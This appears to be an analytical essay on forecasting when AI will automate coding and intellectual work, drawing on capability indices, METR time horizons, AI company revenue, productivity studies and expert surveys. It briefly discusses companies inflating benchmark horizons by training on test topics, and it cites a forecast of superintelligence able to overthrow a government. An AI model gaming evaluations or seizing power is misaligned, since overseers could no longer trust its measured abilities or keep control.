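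*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that the Epoch Capabilities Index assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Those models came out about 14 months apart, in June 2024 and August 2025, so scores rose by roughly 17 points a year. Results on individual benchmarks make these scores easier to interpret. For example, GPT-5 mini has an index score of about 142, and it scored 78% on a mock high-school mathematics competition but only 19% on FrontierMath.

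ECI is useful for checking whether METR's trend is peculiar to software. *METR Time Horizons* points out that ECI's growth rate roughly doubled in early 2024, around when horizons began to lengthen faster. That agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration came from METR's choice of tasks. The check is only partly independent, because many of ECI's tests also have answers that a computer can mark, and companies have worked hard to train models on such problems.

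ECI is harder to use for forecasting a date. As with IQ, a rise from 140 to 150 need not be the same improvement as one from 150 to 160. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this objection at length. People are also hard to place on the scale, since some tests are trivial for them and hard for AI. Forecasters who want a date therefore usually convert ECI scores into time horizons.

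### From a time horizon to a date

The calculation needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a threshold:

number of doublings = log₂(threshold / starting horizon)

Daniel Kokotajlo's threshold for the Automated Coder is an 80% horizon of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours. Starting from 3 hours in April 2026, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 667, or about 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, it would reach the threshold in about 37 months, in mid-2029.

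Newer measurements barely change this result. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. Its 80% horizon would be 4 to 10 hours if it is four to ten times shorter, as it was for the earlier models. Extrapolating from the April starting point with a four-month doubling time gives about 7 hours for September.

The choice of threshold affects the forecast less than the required success rate does. Kokotajlo cut his threshold from three work-years to one because he was so impressed by Opus 4.6, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The difference is only 1.6 doublings, or about six months. At a 50% success rate, a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026 would reach one work-year in mid-2028, about a year earlier than at 80%.

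The result is most sensitive to the doubling time, especially if it changes along the way. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time the previous one took, and the first takes d months, then n doublings take:

total time = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

All the dates below start from 3 hours in April 2026 at 80% success.

| Doubling time | One work-year | Three work-years |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months throughout | January 2029 | July 2029 |
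| 4 months throughout | May 2029 | December 2029 |
| 7 months throughout | September 2031 | August 2032 |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% quicker than the last | May 2028 | July 2028 |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 20% quicker than the last | September 2027 | October 2027 |
| 4 months at first, each doubling 10% slower than the last | January 2031 | May 2032 |

If the doubling time changed by 10% with each doubling, the change would be very difficult to detect in a year of noisy measurements, but it would bring the date forward by a year or push it back by 20 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months, in August 2029. No real system will have an infinite horizon, but this result shows why the threshold hardly matters to people who expect the trend to accelerate. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for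 the Automated Coder was mid-2028. A constant doubling time of four months would reach his threshold about a year later, so he must have expected some acceleration.

One argument for acceleration is that long tasks require many of the same skills. A worker who can run a six-month project needs few new skills to run a twelve-month one, whereas a worker who can only answer emails may need many to manage a project. AI could also speed up the research that lets it complete longer tasks.

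The record gives this limited support. METR compared three curves for models released up to March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which becomes infinite at a finite date. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a commenter pointed out that the accelerating curve in the *AI 2027* scenario reached four hours by the end of 2025. The best model in METR's data from December had an 80% horizon of just over an hour.

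Growth in time horizons sped up in 2024, but part of that may come from the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 26 AIs and 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range during 2024, but their 50% horizons have since risen from about half an hour to a working week without slowing down.

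### Objections to the trend

Benchmarks provide evidence sooner than economic data, since METR can test a model in one or two weeks without waiting for it to spread through the economy. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains that nobody in 2025 could extrapolate the test scores of 2035's AIs, because tests hard enough to challenge them did not exist. Time horizons avoid this problem because they are measured in hours, a scale that can be extended past the tasks that anyone has built. The AI Futures Project considers the time-horizon trend flawed but the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding.

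Extending the scale does not show what a 2,000-hour horizon would mean. METR gives its human testers little background, so an eight-hour task resembles a day's work for a new contractor, and an employee who knows the project might finish it much sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. Kokotajlo based his change from three years to one on how impressive a model seemed, and he could just as reasonably have chosen a different number.

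Because horizons grow exponentially, a tenfold error in the threshold shifts the forecast by only about 13 months at a four-month doubling time. But METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. If AI had a one-year horizon in software and a two-hour horizon in another field, the other field would be about 40 months behind, assuming its horizon grew equally fast. That assumption is reasonable because METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but it matters much more for a forecast of Top-Expert-Dominating AI than for one of the Automated Coder.

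A long horizon need not reflect general ability. The satirical *METR Time Horizon 2.0* applies the method to Microsoft Excel and finds that, at 80% reliability, Excel completes tasks that would take an unaided person 6.5 hours, more than twice Mythos Preview's figure. Excel does well because the author picked 23 tasks that suit it, and any other horizon also depends on who chose the tasks and why.

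AI companies may also train their models for the test. The best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a company could lengthen its measured horizon by training its models on those topics, perhaps without meaning to. METR has since enlarged its suite, and it insists that providers do not retain data from its private tasks. Such a gain can be real, since training on realistic software jobs also makes models better at software jobs, but it shouldn't be taken as evidence of equal progress in law or management.

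In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin rejects the graph more thoroughly, arguing that the benchmark's design is not good enough to justify its influence. A reply on Transformer objected to the statement that the graph "cannot be saved". It argued that the graph clearly contains some information, so the right question is how far to update on it.

Ignoring the graph of time horizons completely means giving it a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. This assumes that horizons were equally likely to rise from half an hour to a week in under two years whether AI was about to automate programming or was decades away from it, which seems very unlikely. A ratio fairly close to 1 is easier to defend when forecasting the automation of all intellectual work, because AI could become excellent at self-contained software tasks and stay poor at much else.

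### The gap between scores and usable work

METR added tasks that require judgement to its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, AI systems designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them good enough to use. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They have improved at designing evaluations, since METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. But there are too few such tasks to give a trend.

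AI companies see the same gap in their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well agents handle tasks assigned by the company's researchers. The agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). That implies a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, compared with about forty hours on METR's tasks. Success also varied with the kind of work. The agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

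The gap is wider at 80% success. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, calculated horizons of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal work and 9 minutes for Google's. The horizons he would expect from the same models' ECI scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

If internal horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap delays the forecast by only 20 months. Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, OpenAI's horizon would reach a work-year in early 2031. If it doubles every eight months instead, it would reach a work-year in 2035. Naam found that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies, which favours the later date, but this is only four months of data from one company. He also discusses the objection that some of the employees' requests were impossible. If more than one in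 five were, no AI could succeed at 80% of them. Anthropic, which may be ahead, has not published comparable data.

Benchmark scores can overstate how much usable work an AI produces, partly because code that passes automatic tests may still fail human review. SWE-bench tests whether an AI can fix real bugs from public software projects, and a repair passes if it satisfies the project's automatic tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected about half of the repairs that passed, mainly for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions. If the same were true at every task length, an AI would need to pass the tests every time to produce acceptable code half the time. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would then be far shorter for acceptable code than for code that passes.

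Two tests of AI on paid work produced very different results in autumn 2025. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September, professionals from 44 occupations compared AI's work with an experienced colleague's, without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's work at least as good in just under half of cases. A month later, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. GDPval's tasks are clearly specified and come with the necessary background documents, while the freelance projects are often long and may involve video or three-dimensional design.

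Scores on the Remote Labor Index did not stay low. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This suggests that rapid improvement is not limited to tidy, automatically scored tests, because people judge the index's projects as finished pieces of work.

The index can also be extrapolated, though only crudely. A percentage cannot keep doubling, so it is better to extrapolate the odds of success (successes divided by failures), which rose 27-fold in 13 months, from 1/39 to about 0.7. At that rate, the best agent would reach 80% in mid-2027 and 90% a few months later. However, two data points are a very weak basis for a trend, and the projects that AI still fails are probably the hardest ones.

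Even a benchmark score of 90% would leave much of what employees do unmeasured. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave these two models and four others tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest ECI scores of any models at the time.

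## Reading revenue, use and economic output

When Epoch AI tried six models on its own daily work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Companies that buy AI make a similar judgement each time they decide whether to keep paying for it, and AI companies' revenue reflects those decisions. Some forecasters trust revenue more than any benchmark score, and think it is far too low for human-level AI to be close.

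### The argument from missing revenue

The argument has four premises:

1. Customers pay for AI that works and stop paying for AI that doesn't.
2. Revenue is hard to game. A company can train a model to pass a test, but it can't easily make customers keep buying something useless.
3. AI that could do nearly all intellectual work would earn sums close to the wages of the people it could replace.
4. AI companies earn a tiny fraction of those wages.

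If all four are true, today's AI must lack something that employers pay people for.

Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argued that AI companies' revenue was four orders of magnitude lower because their models were nowhere near as capable as those workers. He dismissed the usual explanation, that new technology takes time to spread, as "cope". He argued that an AI that really was like a human worker would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes. Employers also struggle to tell good candidates from bad ones, but they could start another copy of an AI they already trusted. He quoted Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants join an economy immediately, without waiting for it to reorganise around them.

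Patel thought the missing ability was learning on the job. He described a dinner with a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replied that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training programme for each small part of their job, and those parts differ between laboratories and from day to day.

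His figure of four orders of magnitude was exaggerated. In the third quarter of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $5 billion, or $20 billion at an annual rate. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year, that is about 1,500 times the companies' revenue, or just over three orders of magnitude. A year later, the two companies took in $27 billion in a quarter, and the ratio had fallen to about 280.

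Low revenue is good evidence that AI can't yet do nearly all intellectual work, but few people think it can. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast objected that reasonable people with short timelines do not say AGI is already here. Forecasting 2029 from revenue requires either a trend to extend or a reason to think that revenue must become enormous before human-level AI arrives.

In 2025, Patel expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, but to need further breakthroughs before they earned trillions. He put AGI a decade or two away. In November 2026, he moved his forecast for superintelligence to 2030 because he thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and will then speed up research so much that it soon gains the other abilities. Revenue had little to do with the change. If he is right, AI could remain poor at office work, and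 its revenue correspondingly limited, until shortly before it surpassed all humans.

### What revenue does and doesn't measure

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Customers are certainly paying for something they want, since curiosity and pilot projects could hardly explain a twelvefold rise on that scale.

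Price changes make revenue harder to interpret. Anthropic told investors that price cuts and discounts had reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, so customers' use of AI grew faster than their spending.

Losses distort revenue the other way, because investors may be paying for part of what customers receive. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI's losses have widened and that it "remains far off from profitability". Subsidy is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's sales. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, but a 15% profit margin excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' charitable donations.

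User numbers are less informative than revenue. OpenAI has 1.2 billion weekly users but only a little over 100 million subscribers, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI第三季度营收预计增长50%，达到100亿美元*. Its business sales doubled in the third quarter and its consumer sales rose by 20%, and each now accounts for half of its revenue. Business sales matter more for forecasting the automation of work.

The premise about wages is the weakest of the four. Competition pushes prices towards the cost of running the AI, which could be far below the wage of the person it replaces. If AI did $30 trillion worth of work for 5% of what people charge, the companies selling it would earn $1.5 trillion a year, about 14 times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. Forecasters waiting for the 280-fold rise in revenue that human wages would imply would not recognise that AI was already doing this work.

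Companies also choose how much of their AI to sell. In an interview, Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, discussed how the leading companies are shifting computing power from serving customers to research. A company that thinks it is close to automating AI research has a strong reason to do this, so its revenue could slow just as its models become more capable. Its own use of AI brings in no revenue. Patel notes that the OpenAI researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

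### Extending the revenue trend

Forecasters can extrapolate revenue the same way they extrapolate a time horizon. The table gives the latest quarterly figures. OpenAI's earlier revenue is an estimate based on The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), which also reports that revenue almost tripled in a year.

| | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 | Growth in the latest quarter | Growth over a year at that pace |
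|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $17 billion | 47% | 4.7x |
| OpenAI | about $3.5 billion | about $6.8 billion | $10 billion | nearly 50% | about 5x |
| Both | about $5 billion | about $18 billion | $27 billion | about 47% | about 4.7x |

In July 2026 the two companies had a combined annualised revenue of about $100 billion. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, or 1,200 times as much. If revenue multiplies by g every year, the time it takes to reach a threshold is:

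years = ln(threshold / starting revenue) / ln(g)

| Growth per year | $1 trillion | $30 trillion (roughly knowledge workers' wages) | $120 trillion (world output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | late 2029 | late 2034 | late 2036 |
| 3x | August 2028 | September 2031 | early 2033 |
| 5x | late 2027 | early 2030 | late 2030 |
| 10x | mid-2027 | early 2029 | mid-2029 |

The world economy will also grow, but at 5% a year this adds less than four months to any date in the 3x row. The growth rate of revenue matters much more than the threshold. At 10x a year, the dates for replacing all wages and matching all output are only about seven months apart.

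Kokotajlo has used this calculation as a rough check on his forecasts, with the date when AI revenue makes up most of the world economy as a proxy for the arrival of AGI. The result was a date in the early 2030s. He gave this estimate some weight, but less than he gave the AI Futures Project's model.

His colleague Eli Lifland doubts that it deserves much. He asks whose revenue a forecaster should extrapolate, since OpenAI's and Nvidia's lead to different forecasts. The choice between OpenAI and Anthropic matters just as much. If each company kept growing as fast as it did over the past year, Anthropic's revenue would equal current world output in mid-2029 and OpenAI's around the start of 2034. More recent data would put OpenAI's date later still, because its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s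 Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Lifland also objects to assuming constant exponential growth. Start-ups usually grow more slowly as they get larger, so a forecaster should expect the same of AI companies unless there is a reason not to. But past companies don't offer an alternative growth curve to use for AGI. No company's revenue has ever grown to the size of the world economy, so precedents alone would imply that AGI never arrives.

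The date at which revenue would reach world output depends heavily on how quickly growth slows. Suppose revenue grows fivefold in the first year, and the logarithm of the yearly growth factor then shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. With no reduction, revenue reaches world output in late 2030. With a 10% reduction, it does so in early 2032, and with 20%, in early 2036. With 30%, the yearly growth factors start at about 5, 3.1, 2.2 and 1.7, and revenue levels off at about $21 trillion, below world output.

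Software companies' growth normally levels off a year or two after they find a successful product, but OpenAI and Anthropic have so far kept more than doubling their revenue each year, even after it reached billions of dollars, as *the tables have turned on ai sceptics* points out. The same piece notes that Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, equivalent to 80-fold growth over a year. Extrapolating from one quarter is risky, however. Anthropic's filing shows growth of 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, so the yearly pace dropped from about 35-fold to less than fivefold in three months.

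One reply to Lifland suggested watching how long the growth lasts, because a company with a single successful product should slow down, while one whose models keep becoming useful for new kinds of work need not slow down. The reply proposed that revenue still more than doubling each year at around $100 billion would be a sign of something unusual. OpenAI and Anthropic combined have now reached that size and are still growing well above that rate, although OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is a reason for caution.

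AI companies themselves hesitate to bet that revenue will keep growing at its recent rate. *Dario Amodei*, a summary of a February 2026 interview with Anthropic's chief executive, reports that the company's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. Amodei still thought it would be reckless to buy $1 trillion of computing power a year, because Anthropic could go bankrupt if the revenue came even one year late. At tenfold annual growth, a one-year delay would leave the company with a tenth of the income it expected.

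### Fitting revenue to capability

The AI Futures Project has a way to avoid some of Lifland's objections. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, relate revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead of the calendar. They use the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer, which excludes chip makers such as Nvidia. It has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

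revenue = starting revenue × 10^(ECI points gained / 15)

The best models have been gaining about 15 points a year, so for now this method gives the same tenfold annual growth as a simple extrapolation. The two methods give different forecasts when AI progress changes speed. Revenue would grow 4.6-fold a year if a shortage of data centres slowed progress to 10 points a year, and 100-fold if automated research doubled it to 30 points.

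The authors adjust the fit, expecting revenue growth to slow soon and assuming that revenue currently grows five- to sevenfold a year. With ECI rising by 15 points a year, that means revenue grows tenfold for about every 18 to 21 points. They then have to guess the leading company's annual revenue when it builds an Automated Coder. At those growth rates, a tenfold error in the guess would move the forecast date by 14 to 17 months.

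AI Futures Project acknowledges that revenue also depends on the share of computing power used to serve customers and on the profit made from it, neither of which the fit includes. Even with those held constant, revenue might not be an exponential function of ECI. One reason for doubt is that companies with equally capable models can earn very different amounts. OpenAI's best model caught up with Anthropic's on ECI in November, but OpenAI's revenue in the latest full quarter was only about 60% of Anthropic's.

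In August, extrapolating revenue, time horizons and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers) gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo found this reassuring because he had chosen his estimates before seeing the results. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people supplied all the estimates and admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They gave coding uplift the most weight because it is clearer what level of uplift would correspond to an Automated Coder. None of the simple extrapolations listed in Lifland and colleagues' November update uses revenue.

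### Whether the economy has to change first

Slow economic growth is evidence against imminent human-level AI only if AI would transform the economy before it reaches human level. The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued for years about whether it would.

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so, so the change would be obvious. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, someone will build a slightly worse one. It would be worth almost as much, and companies competing for profit would use it. AI that is very good at improving itself should likewise come after AI that is only moderately good at it.

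Yudkowsky thinks small improvements can have sudden, enormous effects. For example, human brains resemble chimpanzees' brains and are only about three times as large, but only humans have built rockets. Similarly, a nuclear reactor does little until each splitting atom causes, on average, at least one more to split, after which the reaction grows by itself. He also expected regulation to keep early AI out of large parts of the economy, so economic growth might remain ordinary until very late.

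Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. AI companies, by contrast, try to make every model useful, so the gains should arrive more gradually.

Christiano and Yudkowsky later compared their probabilities that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's view by a likelihood ratio of at least 2. But this is evidence about how suddenly AI's abilities improve, not how soon they affect economic output.

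Economic data support parts of both views. AI companies' revenue grew severalfold a year for several years before human-level AI, as Christiano's reasoning would suggest, and millions of people now use AI at work. But world output is growing far less than 19% a year. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now thinks that, if nobody slows development, there is a one-in-three chance of superintelligence that could overthrow the government within a year. If that happened and output then doubled in a year, there would have been no time for the four-year doubling he had predicted.

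A forecaster doesn't have to decide which of them is right. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that the economy changes first. If it does, and human-level AI is coming by 2029, she would give an 80% chance that growth would already be unusually fast. If the economy doesn't change first, she would put that chance at 5%. The probability of seeing ordinary growth even though human-level AI is near is then:

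0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.5

If human-level AI is far away, ordinary growth is almost certain, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.5 and her odds of human-level AI by 2029 halve. Even if she were sure that growth would have sped up on Christiano's view, the ratio would fall only to 0.38. Flat growth therefore can't be decisive for someone who gives Yudkowsky's view a substantial probability.

### How long diffusion takes

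Narayanan and Kapoor interpret low revenue and flat output differently from Patel. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between improving AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to use those products well. Methods can improve in months, but organisations change only as fast as people, contracts and laws do. They therefore expect a long delay before AI is widely used, however capable the models become.

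Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after they redesigned their buildings and production lines around small motors on individual machines, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against confusing access with use. A survey found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

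Where mistakes can kill people, the lag should be longer still. Hospitals need evidence that a system is safe, and someone has to accept responsibility when it fails. Byrnes's example of skilled immigrants also supports this point. A foreign programmer may start work within weeks of arriving, while a foreign surgeon may have to spend years requalifying, and neither delay has much to do with how good the newcomer is at the job.

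Inertia is different because, as Newman argued, a flexible enough AI would overcome it. Patel and Narayanan could therefore agree about what happens inside a particular company, but Patel would describe it as a missing capability and Narayanan as slow adoption.

Software does not seem to have a 40-year lag. Anthropic's twelvefold growth in one year came largely after coding agents became useful at the end of 2025, so many customers must have adopted them within months. This fits best with Amodei's view in the February interview that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies but not instantly. But programming is an unusually favourable case because buyers understand the technology, automatic tests catch many errors, and regulators rarely have to approve a program. Buying an agent is also much quicker than reorganising a company around it, so fast revenue growth doesn't guarantee fast growth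 in output.

### What happens to output when people use AI

Two studies from 2026 show how much the answer depends on where researchers measure output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to code) per developer doubled. Developers could meet such a target by splitting work into smaller changes or submitting bad ones. But the share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, so the extra code was at least not obviously worse. The study doesn't establish that customers got twice as much useful software.

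Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. They also found no matching rise in downloads.

A simple model can explain most of that gap without assuming that the additional code is useless. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work needed for a release, AI speeds up coding by a factor of k, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then rises by a factor of:

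1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

A 180% increase means that k is 2.8. Releases then rise by 30% if s is about 36%, with the remaining 64% going to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and so on. Even instantaneous coding would raise releases by only 56%. Raising them further would require AI to speed up the other work too, or developers to find ways to do without it.

The most careful evidence on the workforce as a whole comes from surveys done in 2023 and 2024. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked these surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time on average but had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The surveys don't cover the agents that businesses now buy.

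American payroll data gave an early sign of disruption among young workers. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations, even after they accounted for shocks that affected whole companies. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of AI from other changes that affected young programmers and customer-service staff, such as a correction after rapid pandemic hiring. Two months later, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found no shift in the overall mix of American jobs that pointed to widespread disruption by AI.

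National productivity figures are even harder to use. Official estimates published at the time showed American output per hour falling in the first quarter of 2025 and rising at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third. Swings like that could easily hide AI's contribution. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose by about $88 billion between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Even if all of that had been additional American output, it would have increased the total by only 0.3%. The benefit to customers could be several times what they pay and still be difficult to see in the national figures.

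### Telling weak AI from slow adoption

Flat totals can't distinguish between AI that isn't good enough and AI that people haven't adopted, because the total effect depends on both:

time saved = share of work AI can help with × share of that work people give it × fraction of time it saves

Suppose AI halves the time a task takes. If it can help with 10% of all work and people use it for 60% of that, it saves 3% of total working time. It also saves 3% if it can help with 60% of all work and people use it for 10% of that. Full adoption would raise the saving to 5% in the first case and 30% in the second, even with no further improvement in AI.

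Forecasters can tell these possibilities apart by looking at cases where adoption should be easy, or where one factor changes while the others stay the same.

| What to look at | If AI is not capable enough | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| New companies built around AI | They produce little more per worker than established rivals | They produce far more per worker |
| The release of a much better model | Use jumps at companies that have changed nothing else | Use rises slowly, whatever the model |
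| Companies that adopted AI years ago | Gains stay small until models improve | Gains grow as they reorganise, even with the same model |
| AI with full control of a small business | It makes serious mistakes | It does well |

Patel's own experience is a small example. The Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) reported in June that he had spent more than 100 hours building AI tools for his production work and found it hard to get anything like normal human labour from them. Cautious management can't explain this, because he has a tiny organisation, has no regulator to satisfy and wants to use AI. He has since said that GPT-6 still can't edit his videos.

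Wiblin describes more systematic attempts, including a real café and a shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Nobody in these experiments is holding the AI back, so persistent failures must come largely from the AI or its tools. Similarly, the Remote Labor Index measures the quality of finished freelance work, which doesn't require clients to change how they operate. The best AI still failed most of the index's projects in November, so capability was a serious constraint on that work, though it was loosening quickly.

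The surge in spending on coding agents also suggests that capability was the earlier obstacle, since most customers can't have reorganised in the few months between ignoring these tools and paying billions for them. Demirer and colleagues' results suggest that the next obstacle is the other work needed to release software. Researchers could test whether that work needs better AI or only better-organised companies by following software companies that keep using the same model for a year. If their releases catch up with their coding activity, the delay was mostly organisational, but if releases rise only when a new model arrives, AI was not yet good enough at the rest of the job.

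## Reading research milestones

Anyone can see a research milestone on the day it is announced, whereas evidence from following software companies for a year takes that long to collect. Forecasters use milestones in two ways. Some treat a feat that AI has achieved, such as proving a famous conjecture, as a measure of its progress. Others name an ability that AI lacks, such as learning on the job, and argue that human-level AI can't arrive until AI has it. Patel does both, citing the proofs of 2026 and the learning abilities that models still lack.

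### How researchers put dates on milestones

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the best record of when experts expected AI to achieve particular feats. Katja Grace led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues described 39 tasks and gave each respondent four of them, so about 250 people judged each task. Half the respondents gave the years by which a task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that the task would be feasible within each of three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year when the average reached 50%.

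Survey respondents give earlier dates when asked to name years than when asked to name probabilities, and not only for high-level machine intelligence. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) compares the raw answers about automating every occupation. The median answer from people who named years put a 10% chance 40 years away, while the median from those who named probabilities was 2% within 20 years and 10% within 50 years. Nobody knows which form produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

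The forecast dates also depend on how people's answers are combined. Adamczewski merged the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median of people's probabilities instead of the mean. That gave an even chance of full automation by 2073, between the original dates of 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations. He had very little confidence that the median was the better choice. The fitted curves can also misrepresent individual answers. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, although such errors barely affect the overall dates.

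The date a survey gives for a milestone can move by decades without any respondent changing their mind. If the milestone arrives five years before that date, the gap may be due more to the design of the questionnaire than to the pace of AI progress.

### A forecast of 2054 and the events of 2026

In one of the 39 tasks, the AI is given "a list of long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" and has to "solve one without more input from humans". Grace and colleagues gave the Millennium Prize problems and a published collection of other unsolved problems as examples.

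Respondents in 2023 expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a Millennium problem in mathematics, the longest wait for any of the 39 tasks. That was three years after they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers don't strictly contradict each other, because human workers don't normally solve Millennium problems either, and different people may have answered the two questions. But they show that AI researchers considered the mathematics roughly as hard as all other tasks combined.

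AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers, and published the results in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median date of about 2054 for solving such a problem. If each person again judged only about a tenth of the tasks, roughly a hundred people answered this question, too few for the four-year difference from the previous survey to show that researchers had become more pessimistic.

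By the time the results came out, AI had begun to overtake the forecast. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement known before then, based on a square grid, gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős thought this would be true of every arrangement. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014.

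In September, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations by showing that the equations can sometimes break down, or "blow up". Its mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). The agents searched for 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and verifying it.

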